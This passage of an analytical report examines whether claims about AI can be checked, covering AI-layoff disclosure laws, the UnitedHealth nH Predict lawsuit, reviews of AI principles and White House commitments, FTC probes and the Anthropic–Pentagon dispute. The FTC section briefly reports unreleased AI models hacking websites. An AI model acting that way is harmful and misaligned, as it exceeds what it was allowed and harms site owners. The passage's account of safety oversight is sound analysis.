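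If a court accepted that a notice with a false reason is not a proper notice, 200 workers earning $6,000 a month could claim about $2.4 million. An employer that would pay $1 million to avoid admitting the truth would lose less on average by admitting it if its chance of losing in court were above about 42%. The dismissed workers would have a reason to sue, and they know better than any inspector whether software had taken over their tasks. But the court might reject the argument, and an employer can always say that a reorganization caused the layoffs and AI merely followed. For now, the law makes a false answer risky only for an employer whose emails reveal the real reason.

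Connecticut asks companies whether their layoffs have any connection with AI, and a connection is harder to deny than a cause. The law has been in force only since October, too recently to judge. It has no penalty, so, like New York's form, it depends on reporters and former employees to embarrass companies that answer falsely.

New York's AI Labor Information Act would require the most disclosure. Publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees would have to report every year how many people they displaced because of AI, how many hours they cut or added, how many jobs they created and how many positions they chose not to refill (New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026)). The count of unfilled positions would capture losses that layoff notices miss. A number is also easier to contradict than a blank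 box, because a company that reported no unfilled positions while its payroll shrank by a fifth would invite questions.

*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reports that the governor had not taken a public position on the bill after it passed, and that on September 4 lawmakers were still pressing her to act. For New York, Giella's December survey of state laws mentions only the checkbox, so the bill was probably still unsigned then.

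Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* explains that a business that misses the March 1 deadline would owe up to $500 a day, but the state could reduce or waive the penalty if the report arrived within 90 days of a warning. Over a full year, the fines could reach $182,500. A company that falsely reported zero displaced workers on February 28 would not owe this fine, because it applies only to late filing.

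The bill might also encourage honesty by having the department publish totals by industry, region and company size. If individual reports stayed confidential, a company could admit that AI had displaced 300 people without making headlines, so even a small risk of punishment could be enough to make it tell the truth. But former employees and journalists could not compare the company's report with what they know, so the department would have to do all the checking.

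A critic of the bill, quoted in a National Law Review article, suggested that New York should get data from AI labs instead of relying mainly on employers. A lab can see how much a customer uses its models but not whether the customer laid anyone off. The two kinds of data would be more useful together, since the department could first examine reports from companies whose AI use rose sharply just before a layoff.

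The federal bill, from Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, would do most to fill the gap between New York's form and Challenger's tally, because employers nationwide would get the same questions. It has supporters in both parties, and House members introduced a version in June 2026. Its reports would still contain only what employers chose to attribute to AI.

Heavier penalties can backfire if admitting the truth is also expensive. Another New York proposal, the automation displacement protection act, would impose civil penalties of up to $10,000 a day for willful violations, and violators could also owe back pay and lose state grants for five years. But an employer that admits to displacing workers with AI would have to give them a 90-day transition of continued work, pay or retraining. Three months' pay for 200 workers earning $6,000 a month would cost $3.6 million. Employers would have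 a new reason to say that something else caused the cuts, and the penalties would deter them only if the state could prove that AI was the cause.

The New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Workforce Impact Transparency Act* (2026), a separate bill, handles the unclear question better. It would write the AI statement into the WARN Act and require employers to state whether AI caused the losses "in whole or in part" and to estimate the percentage of positions affected, if they know it. It has no penalty clause, but it would set up a two-year program to evaluate the data's accuracy, among other things.

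The state could also apply Farrell and Gibbons's result at almost no cost by requiring employers to attach to the form anything they have told investors, staff or the press in the past year about AI and their headcount. An official would only need to check whether those statements were consistent with the form, not establish what caused the layoff. An employer that had praised AI's savings on an earnings call would then have to explain why it left the AI box blank, or be more careful on the next call.

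## UnitedHealth: the promise that clinicians make coverage decisions

New York's form has no penalty for a wrong answer, but a customer can sue an insurer for breaking a promise in its contract. UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, promised in its contracts that clinicians would decide which care it pays for. Patients and their families are suing the company, alleging that software called nH Predict made the decisions.

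The customers bought Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that replace the government's Medicare coverage for older and disabled Americans. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026). Lokken's family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. Potter is a former Cigna executive who now criticizes the insurance industry.

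### What nH Predict estimates

The software compares a patient leaving hospital with similar past patients and estimates how much care the new patient will need. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists its outputs, which include the likely length of stay in a skilled nursing facility, the amount of therapy, the expected recovery, the risk of a return to hospital and the help the patient will need at home.

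The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of physicians' judgment, regardless of what the patient's own doctor recommended, and that employees had to follow the estimates or risk losing their jobs.

UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict guides care and does not decide coverage. Its subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals. They can approve care but not deny it. A coordinator who can't establish that a stay is medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 physicians, who applies Medicare's criteria to the patient's records without relying on the tool. Coordinators use the tool to plan discharges and to help decide when to review each stay.

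This is more detailed than the company's earlier position. In 2025 the judge wrote that UnitedHealth denied using nH Predict at all. The two accounts are consistent only if the company was denying that it used the tool for coverage decisions.

### Why the contract claims survived

The plaintiffs brought seven claims, and UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss them all. Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). One of the five alleged that UnitedHealth had handled insurance claims in bad faith, and others relied on state laws that require insurers to evaluate claims reasonably. The federal Medicare Act overrides state law on the subjects it regulates, including how these plans decide coverage. A court would have to set its own standard to rule on whether nH Predict was a reasonable way to decide.

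In the two surviving claims, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth broke its contract and that it violated the implied covenant of good faith, a duty not to deprive the other side of what the contract promises. Both rest on a sentence in the policy documents, where UnitedHealth says that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about the care members receive. The sentence doesn't mention AI. Tunheim reasoned that to settle these claims, the court only has to ask whether UnitedHealth did what its own documents said.

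The patients in this lawsuit can't argue that deciding coverage by software is unreasonable, but they can argue that UnitedHealth told them clinicians would decide. If the company had said this only in a press release, the contract claims would have had little basis. Because the statement is in the contract, it binds UnitedHealth, and a court can check whether the company kept to it.

Tunheim also removed an obstacle that could have made the promise unenforceable. Medicare patients normally have to complete a four-stage appeal before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that neared the end of the process. If that is true, the company controlled who could reach a court and could break its contract without being held liable. Tunheim assumed the allegations were true, as judges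 do at this stage of a case, and let the plaintiffs skip the remaining appeals.

UnitedHealth asked him to reconsider. He refused in June 2025, but confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of the policy's terms.

### What the sentence could cost

The amount at stake depends on how the court measures the loss. One of the plaintiffs' theories is that they overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review by clinicians they had paid for. They call the overpayment a "price premium". The alternative is compensation for the harm the breach caused.

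These measures could give very different totals. Suppose 100,000 people qualify. If each would have paid $10 a month less for a plan in which software decided, they overpaid by $12 million a year in total. If each instead lost ten days of care worth $400 a day, the total is $400 million. But measuring lost care may require the court to decide whether each patient was entitled to it, which would bring the case back toward the questions that the Medicare Act reserves for federal rules.

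The smaller measure has problems too. Many Medicare Advantage plans charge no premium beyond the standard Medicare one, so an overpayment may be hard to show. UnitedHealth also sought to use the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts won't second-guess a price filed with a regulator. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) objected that the company had known about the price theory since 2023 and had raised this defense more than a year after the deadline. On September 1 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed the defense anyway.

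The sentence has already led a court to order UnitedHealth to disclose internal records, which a reporter checking a press release could not have forced it to do. In *Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, who handles the case's pretrial disputes, required the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians. UnitedHealth must also produce records of the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, of how naviHealth paid and disciplined its coordinators and physicians, and of the internal AI Review Board's oversight of the tool. It does not have to produce the source code.

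Elkins cited a 2024 Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account, but also a simpler one, in which naviHealth's staff applied the rules more strictly than their predecessors and would have done so without the software.

By late 2026, no court had decided whether nH Predict determines coverage, a question Elkins left for later. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask to represent everyone in their position, and set December 2027 as the trial-ready date. Those dates may slip, because in September Elkins extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to October 14 and asked both sides to propose new dates for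 the rest of the schedule.

If the plaintiffs win, the cheapest response for other insurers may be to delete such promises from next year's documents. Grossman's argument about silence implies that customers should be suspicious of the omission, but few compare one year's policy with the last.

### How software can matter when a doctor decides

UnitedHealth's account and the plaintiffs' may both be partly true, because software can change the outcome without making the decision, for example by affecting how often a case is reviewed. Suppose careful physicians who never see the tool's estimate wrongly end 5% of the stays they review. A patient whose case is reviewed once has a 5% chance of a wrong denial. If the case is reviewed three times and the mistakes are independent, the chance is about 14%. A tool that prompts more reviews would therefore lead to more wrong denials, even though doctors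 made every decision. UnitedHealth says that coordinators set the review schedule using their own clinical judgment, and that Medicare requires periodic assessments.

The coordinators' incentives could have a similar effect. Potter reports that naviHealth set a target in 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the software projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a projected stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to an average, a coordinator who let one patient stay three days longer needed other patients to leave early by nearly three days in total. Coordinators can't deny care, but they choose which cases to refer to the physicians who can. The pay and discipline records that Elkins ordered should show how strictly naviHealth enforced the target.

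A doctor's decision may involve very little review. In March 2023, the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total, compared with 75,000 hours if they had spent 15 minutes on each case.

The system behind these denials, PxDx, was a simple matching program. It compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for that diagnosis. Doctors then signed off on the mismatches in batches and, according to ProPublica, did not open the patients' files.

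Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx sped up payment for routine procedures, that the technology was simple sorting and not AI, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of them. This is a fair answer to part of the criticism, since a doctor doesn't need 15 minutes to see that a billing code is wrong. But if the mismatches needed no medical judgment, the doctors' signatures added only the appearance of it. Patients who had already received the treatment could also still owe the bill.

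Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. *The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026* (Albarazi, 2026) lists the case with Lokken's and a similar one against Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict.

### Do reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

Even if a doctor opens the file and has time to read it, the review is useful only if the doctor notices when the software is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that relied on people to oversee algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask, and that the policies therefore make flawed tools look acceptable. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm.

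Later research partly supports him. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination improved results when the person alone was better than the AI. An experienced physician reviewing a crude length-of-stay estimate might be such a case.

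Physicians can still be misled by AI suggestions. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with ChatGPT's suggestions available. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored about 73%, against 85% for the others, although all 44 had completed 20 hours of training that included evaluating AI output critically. The trial was small, and diagnosing a written case is different from deciding whether an insurer should pay for another week in a nursing facility.

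UnitedHealth's stated arrangement would avoid this problem, because a physician who doesn't rely on the estimate isn't deferring to it. That is a better design than asking a doctor to approve or reject the software's recommendation. Whether naviHealth's physicians worked that way depends partly on whether the files they received included the estimate.

### Figures that would make the claim checkable

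**Time per case** is the easiest to work out. If 122 physicians each work 1,800 hours a year, they have about 13 million minutes in total. That allows about 33 minutes per case if 400,000 cases are referred a year, or about three minutes if 4 million are. UnitedHealth has told the court how many physicians it has, so an outsider would need only the number of cases to calculate an upper limit on the average time per case.

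**The rate of overruling** is harder to interpret. Suppose reviewers overrule the software in 2% of cases. The software may be wrong 2% of the time and reviewers catch every mistake, or it may be wrong 10% of the time and they catch one in five. An insurer could find out which by planting cases with known errors among the real ones, as Qazi and colleagues did, and could publish the share that reviewers caught.

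**Authority to overrule** means a reviewer can depart from the software's estimate without penalty. Targets, bonuses and disciplinary rules are better evidence of this authority than job titles.

Appeal reversals show how often a second look changes the result, but only for people who appeal. The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from the plaintiffs' figure for the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Potter adds that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals, leaving 99,800 denials that nobody reexamined. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%.

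The figures for the whole Medicare Advantage industry are less extreme. In 2023 insurers denied 3.2 million requests, patients appealed about 12% of those denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. So at least 300,000 denials, or about one in ten, were overturned. Some of those reversals probably happened because the first request was missing paperwork. An insurer could estimate the error rate among denials that nobody appealed by having outside doctors examine a random sample of them. A sample of 500 would give an estimate accurate to within about four percentage points.

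State legislators have begun to regulate insurers' use of AI. Laws in California, Texas and Arizona cover some of these measures:

| Measure | What the laws require |
|---|---|
| Time per case | Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually. None of the three sets a minimum time. |
| Rate of overruling | California requires insurers to review their tools' accuracy periodically. None of the three requires them to publish how often staff overrule the software. |
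| Authority to overrule | California reserves medical-necessity denials for licensed clinicians, Texas bars automated systems from making them even in part, and Arizona requires independent medical judgment. |
| Appeal reversals | The three AI laws don't require insurers to publish them, though a California regulator already reports the results of independent medical reviews. |

California and Texas also let regulators inspect the tools. The laws are stricter about who must decide than about whether that person gives the decision any thought, so an insurer whose doctors sign decisions in batches might comply with the wording in some states.

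They also offer little to patients like Lokken, because the Medicare Act would probably override them for Medicare Advantage plans under the reasoning that ended five of the seven claims. A federal rule requires these plans to consider each patient's medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes, but enforcing it is mainly the government's job.

An insurer could go further by writing the kind of warranty Grossman proposes into its contract, promising an extra payment for each denial overturned on appeal. The payment would have to be large, because most patients never appeal. Suppose each wrong denial saves the insurer $4,000, and 12% of wrongly denied patients appeal and win. The insurer keeps an average of $3,520 per wrong denial, so the extra payment has to be about $29,000 to cancel the gain. If only 0.2% appeal and win, it has to be about $2 million. If outside doctors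 also checked a random tenth of the denials that nobody appealed, and the insurer made the same payment for every error they found, the required payment would fall to about $35,000.

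## Published AI principles: what outside reviews found

UnitedHealth's promise about clinicians exposed the company to a lawsuit because it was in a contract. Most companies publish their AI principles on a website or in an annual report, so a customer who suspects that a company ignores them usually has no contract to rely on. Researchers have tried to check compliance instead, mostly by comparing a company's principles with its other public information. This evidence is limited because a company may follow rules it hasn't published and ignore some that it has.

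### What 2,972 companies disclose

The largest of these reviews is *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the UN agency UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which belongs to the news and information company Thomson Reuters. Its questionnaire is based on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The two organizations chose companies in 11 sectors, giving more weight to sectors where AI seemed riskier for workers and favoring the largest companies in each.

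A language model read each company's annual reports, policies and web pages and filled in the questionnaire. It was supposed to credit a company with a practice only if the documents stated it explicitly, and it recorded unclear cases as "insufficient information". Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

| What the company disclosed | Share of companies |
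|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| AI training for staff | 31% |
| At least one kind of AI impact assessment | 28% |
| A policy to limit AI's harm to workers | 14% |
| Use of a formal AI governance framework | 13% |
| A policy ensuring that a person oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| Structured AI training across the company | 12% |
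| A way for staff to complain about AI | 2.3% |

In general, fewer companies disclose practices that cost more to run. A board can add AI to a committee's duties in one meeting, but a complaints channel needs staff to answer complaints. The intended audience may also explain part of the pattern. Companies write annual reports for investors, who want to hear about strategy, and may describe a complaints channel only on the staff intranet.

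About 369 of the 2,972 companies (12.4%) reported a policy on human oversight of AI. Among the 836 that reported an impact assessment, about 240 (28.7%) also reported an oversight policy, compared with roughly 129 (6%) of the other 2,136. Companies that reported an assessment were therefore nearly five times as likely to report an oversight policy. Perhaps companies that look for problems also assign someone to deal with them, or perhaps some companies publish more about everything. Either way, a policy doesn't show that the reviewers catch mistakes.

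Similarly, many companies that offered training offered only a limited form of it. Besides the 12% with structured training, 10% offered only informal or one-off sessions, 6% trained particular teams, and 1% mainly trained managers. Only 8.1% published figures on how many people took part or what effect the training had. Accenture publishes such figures, but they don't show who keeps a job.

### A closer look at the worker protections

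In their chapter on workers, Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO conclude that companies "do not demonstrate adequate protections for workers". The word "demonstrate" is fair because it covers only what companies show publicly. The two organizations note that the 86% without a disclosed policy include companies that have one and don't publicize it, and write elsewhere that a lack of disclosure "does not confirm inaction". But in the same chapter they also suggest that employees are "ill-prepared" for AI and that many organizations lack a way to handle complaints about it, and public documents can't support either conclusion.

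The 14% figure may also be too high. Three-quarters of those companies listed several kinds of safeguard, often without explaining how any of them worked, and 9% gave little or no detail. The review contrasts a general promise to protect employees' privacy, which nobody could enforce, with a ban on intrusive monitoring tools or a yearly bias audit of screening software. An employee could tell whether the company had followed the ban or carried out the audit.

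Roughly 19% to 23% of companies in the UK and the rest of Europe had safeguards of this kind, compared with 7% to 9% in Latin America, Africa and Asia. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO suggest that stronger rules on workplace rights may be the reason. If so, some of the European safeguards that look voluntary exist to comply with the law. None of these examples concerns keeping a job, so a company could protect its employees' privacy and still replace them.

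The smallest figures are the least reliable. About 68 companies (2.3%) were recorded as having a complaints mechanism, and about a quarter of those pointed to a general whistleblowing channel. If the language model wrongly credited one company in 100 with a mechanism, about 30 of the 68 would be mistakes. The same error rate would barely change the 43.7% with a strategy. The methodology doesn't include the error rate found in the spot checks. One page also gives the share of companies using a governance framework as 28.7% instead of 13%, apparently because someone copied the wrong number.

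Fowler's *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* describes a separate analysis of 1,000 companies by the same initiative. Of the companies with an AI strategy, 71% included principles such as ethical, safe or trustworthy AI, but only 41% made their AI policies accessible to employees or required staff to acknowledge them. Employees are usually the first to see a company break its own rules, but they can't recognize a breach if they haven't read the policy.

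### Sixteen companies' commitments to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They agreed to have testers try to make their models do harm, to share information about risks, to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to mark AI-generated sound and images as AI-generated. They also agreed to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

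The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House carried no penalty for a breach, and nobody was assigned to monitor them. Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the companies had kept them in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company stores weights securely, whether it has a program to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to people who need it.

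The team scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, for a total of 480 scores. Two of the researchers assigned each score independently, and the whole team settled disagreements. The researchers used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, so a practice that only a journalist had reported earned no credit.

OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. All 16 companies had reported what their models could do, which also helps sell them, but only five had reported safety evaluations.

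Of the eight commitments, companies did worst on protecting model weights. Their average score is 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results, which is the lowest either way. The figures differ because the abstract lists Palantir, a data analysis company, among the companies with no points on this commitment, while the detailed scores give it full marks.

The overall average slightly overstates the companies' performance. A company that makes no audio or image generators automatically met all four indicators on marking AI content, which gave it as many points as Apple earned in total. Without those four indicators, the average falls to about 47%. Every company also earned a point for belonging to a government-run AI safety consortium, whether or not it did anything there.

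The scores are also less precise than they look. The two researchers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time, so this is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording. For example, one commitment includes "protecting children". They gave Meta credit for this because it works with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

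Companies can exploit the same vagueness when they grade themselves. Salesforce said its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, met the commitment on reporting. The researchers gave Salesforce no point because it had not said that the program covered its AI systems.

The study can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. But these are some of the richest companies in the industry, with the most staff to run safety programs and write about them, and they might have done the same without the White House. An adviser quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* makes the same point about company principles in general: "Companies define principles based on what they're already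 doing." Such a principle may be sincere, and critics can cite it if the company later drops the practice, but announcing it doesn't require the company to change anything.

### How to write a commitment that outsiders can check

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations to governments that ask companies for commitments. Each commitment should state its goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. Commitments should also fit the company, because a business that mostly uses other developers' models has few weights to guard. Finally, companies should publish what they did about each commitment, perhaps six months after making it, and explain which of those steps they would not have taken otherwise.

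The review cites as a good example a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken, but doesn't vouch for those actions. Some of the review's recommendations also appear in a later set of White House commitments on sexual images made without consent. Those commitments give companies such as Meta and Microsoft different duties depending on the services they run.

Only Google and Inflection met the indicator for the 2023 commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams." A company could make a more precise promise: to publish the team's size and budget by March 31, give the team's head the power to delay a product, and report every six months how often that person had used the power. Two researchers reading the same page would rarely disagree about whether the company had kept such a promise. It would also be much harder to make, which is why it would be informative.

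### What large companies say about their own practice

In *Doing versus Saying* (2024), Jacques Bughin, an economist and former McKinsey partner, examined how far large companies had put their responsible-AI rules into practice. He found that only "a fringe of companies" had done so extensively. The study first appeared as a working paper, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2025.

Bughin had already described a survey, probably the same one, in Network Readiness Index's *Translating AI Principles Into Industry Practice* (2023). The survey covered more than 1,500 large companies in ten major countries. About 80% had started on some form of trustworthy AI, but the average company used four of the ten practices he asked about, and only 2% used all ten.

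These numbers come from companies rating themselves, so they probably overstate what companies do. The review of public documents probably understates it, since it misses whatever companies don't publish. Both still found that many companies had started a responsible-AI program and few had a full one, which makes that finding more credible than either study could alone. BCG, a consultancy with an interest in the subject because it advises companies on AI, also reports that nearly half of companies lack the more substantive parts of such a program.

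Bughin found that social pressure was associated more with companies designing responsible-AI rules, which he calls "saying", than with carrying them out. Competitive pressure was associated more with carrying them out. One plausible reason is that campaigners and journalists can see a company's published principles but not its daily operations, so publishing principles is the easiest way to satisfy them. Business customers can see more because they use the product, and they may leave if it gives biased or wrong answers.

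Other explanations are possible. Bughin found that companies with good data, suitable AI systems and skilled staff were further ahead at every stage, and those companies may also face the toughest competitors. It is also unclear whether customers reward the effort, because the 2023 survey found no visible link between responsible-AI practices and the return on AI spending. About 30% of companies called responsible AI a top priority, but often to catch up with their peers, so competition may work partly through imitation.

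If Bughin is right, a campaign for published AI principles can succeed completely and change very little, so people who campaign for better corporate conduct should choose their demands carefully. If they asked how many AI systems a company has delayed or withdrawn, the company would find it harder to satisfy them with a document.

A much smaller study, *Do AI Chatbot Firms Practice What They Preach?* (Moreno and Aaronson, 2025), examined ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. According to George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025), only Google and OpenAI mentioned responsible AI or something similar on their websites, and none of the four companies said who was accountable for harm caused by its chatbot. Responsible-AI terms made up 0.004% of the words (one in 25,000) in three companies' technical documents.

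Four companies are too few to generalize from, and word counts are a poor measure of conduct, since a long technical paper on preventing harmful answers may never use the phrase "responsible AI". The researchers also asked the chatbots about fairness and democratic values and got vague answers, but a chatbot's answers are not reliable evidence of how its developer trained it. The accountability finding is the strongest because it is easy to check and a company could fix the problem with one sentence.

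### When a company's silence is informative

The main objection to reviews of public documents is that a company may follow a practice without publishing it. Wang and colleagues accept this, noting that only one of the eight White House commitments required public reporting. The objection is weaker for practices that a company would be likely to publish if it had them.

Suppose half of all companies have a given practice, and those without it never claim to. The table uses invented publication rates to show how likely a company that says nothing is to have the practice.

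| Practice | Why a company might publish it or not | Share of companies with the practice that publish it | Chance that a silent company has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bounty for reporting flaws in AI | It works only if outsiders know about it | 95% | 5% |
| A policy that a person oversees AI | It reassures customers, but few may ask | 70% | 23% |
| Strong protection for model weights | Details could help a thief | 40% | 38% |
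| A channel for staff complaints about AI | Only employees need to know | 10% | 47% |

Half of the 16 companies scored zero on rewarding people who report flaws. Wang and colleagues call this especially surprising, because companies have every reason to publicize such rewards. This score is therefore better evidence of what companies do than the even lower score for model weights. The finding that 2.3% of companies disclosed a complaints channel is weak evidence of what they do, because they have little reason to put one on a public website.

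Cost also explains why some companies don't publish their AI rules. According to Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 60% of companies worth at least $50 billion had a public AI strategy, against 33% of those worth less than $2 billion. A small manufacturer may have sensible rules in an email from the head of IT but nobody whose job is to write about them. A bank with hundreds of communications staff can't use that as an excuse.

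Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold some details, but it rarely justifies disclosing nothing. Anthropic, for example, says that it has a program to detect insider threats without describing how the program works. For each of the three indicators on model weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that other companies could disclose more without becoming less secure.

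If even a short statement would reveal too much, a trusted outsider can review the details in private and publish only a verdict. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their models directly. An auditor could do the same for a company's security, so that the public would not have to either take the company's word or assume the worst.

The reviews can also err in the company's favor. Because the researchers score documents, a company can raise its score by writing better ones. Wang and colleagues tried to limit this by asking for evidence, though the evidence still came from the company. For instance, to earn the point for empowering its safety team, a company had to identify the team and show that it had adequate resources or authority.

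### When a published promise becomes a liability

A company that voluntarily publishes AI principles can still break US law if its claims are false, even without a contract like UnitedHealth's. The law bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. In general, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

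The FTC has used this power on privacy policies for years. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its promises about users' privacy. Facebook settled without paying a fine, but accepted an order not to misrepresent its privacy practices. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the order. A first broken promise usually costs a company little under this law, but the order exposed Facebook to large penalties for later ones.

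AI developers may now face the same treatment. In the summer of 2026 the FTC opened an investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI, and on October 14 it sent each a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena used to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. A spokesperson confirmed that the investigation concerned potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

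Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand runs to more than 50 pages. The demands cover documents on safeguards and security incidents, including unreleased models hacking websites, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Investigators can therefore compare what a company told the public with what its staff recorded at the time, which none of the academic reviewers could do.

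On October 26 the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. According to Curi (2026), *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, but the FTC did not name them. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

The FTC has made no finding against either company and hasn't said which of their statements, if any, it doubts. Its demand for documents doesn't show that anyone lied. Separately, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14 under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

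Exact promises, such as "We delete your conversations after 30 days", are easier to enforce legally than vague ones, such as "We are committed to responsible AI". Legal risk therefore discourages the specific wording that Wang and colleagues recommend. A careful lawyer will advise a company to use the vague sentence, which is legally safer but somewhat less credible. Governments and large customers can counter this by requiring specific statements before they sign a contract.

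The law also protects consumers more than workers. A false safety claim that leads a customer to choose a chatbot easily fits the definition of deception. An employee who relied on a published principle that AI would "empower people" would usually have to turn to employment law or a contract, and the principle would probably not have changed their rights under either.

Enforcement makes a claim more credible only if it costs companies that mislead people more than it costs honest ones. Suppose a claim about safety testing is worth $10 million in sales. An investigation costs a company $20 million in legal work whether or not the claim is true, and a company that made a false claim loses another $200 million. If the FTC investigates 5% of true claims and 20% of false ones, the expected cost of enforcement is $1 million for an honest company and $44 million for a dishonest one, so only the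 honest company makes the claim.

But if the FTC investigates 60% of the companies that the government dislikes, whatever they have said, an honest company among them expects to lose $12 million by making the claim. That is more than the claim is worth, so the company keeps quiet, as a dishonest one would. Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi writes that the administration's focus on the company appears to confirm this. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, and recent incidents at the company gave the FTC ordinary reasons to investigate. If the warning is right, though, an investigation would be better evidence of a company's relations with the government than of whether it kept its promises.

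## Anthropic and the Pentagon: usage limits that cost the company business

Much of the hostility between Anthropic and the US government goes back to two limits on how the military could use Claude, the company's family of AI models. Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare, in which software kills without a person deciding, and mass surveillance of Americans. When the company refused to drop these limits in February 2026, the government stopped buying from it and tried to make military contractors do the same.

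### How the dispute unfolded

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed a two-year agreement with the company in July 2025 worth up to $200 million. Both usage limits applied throughout, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

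That fall the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the department switch to another vendor.

On February 24, War Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the department would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military, the military's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, it might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced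 that no military contractor could do business with the company.

The department then issued formal designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts, with opposite results:

| | Federal district court in California, August 27 | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
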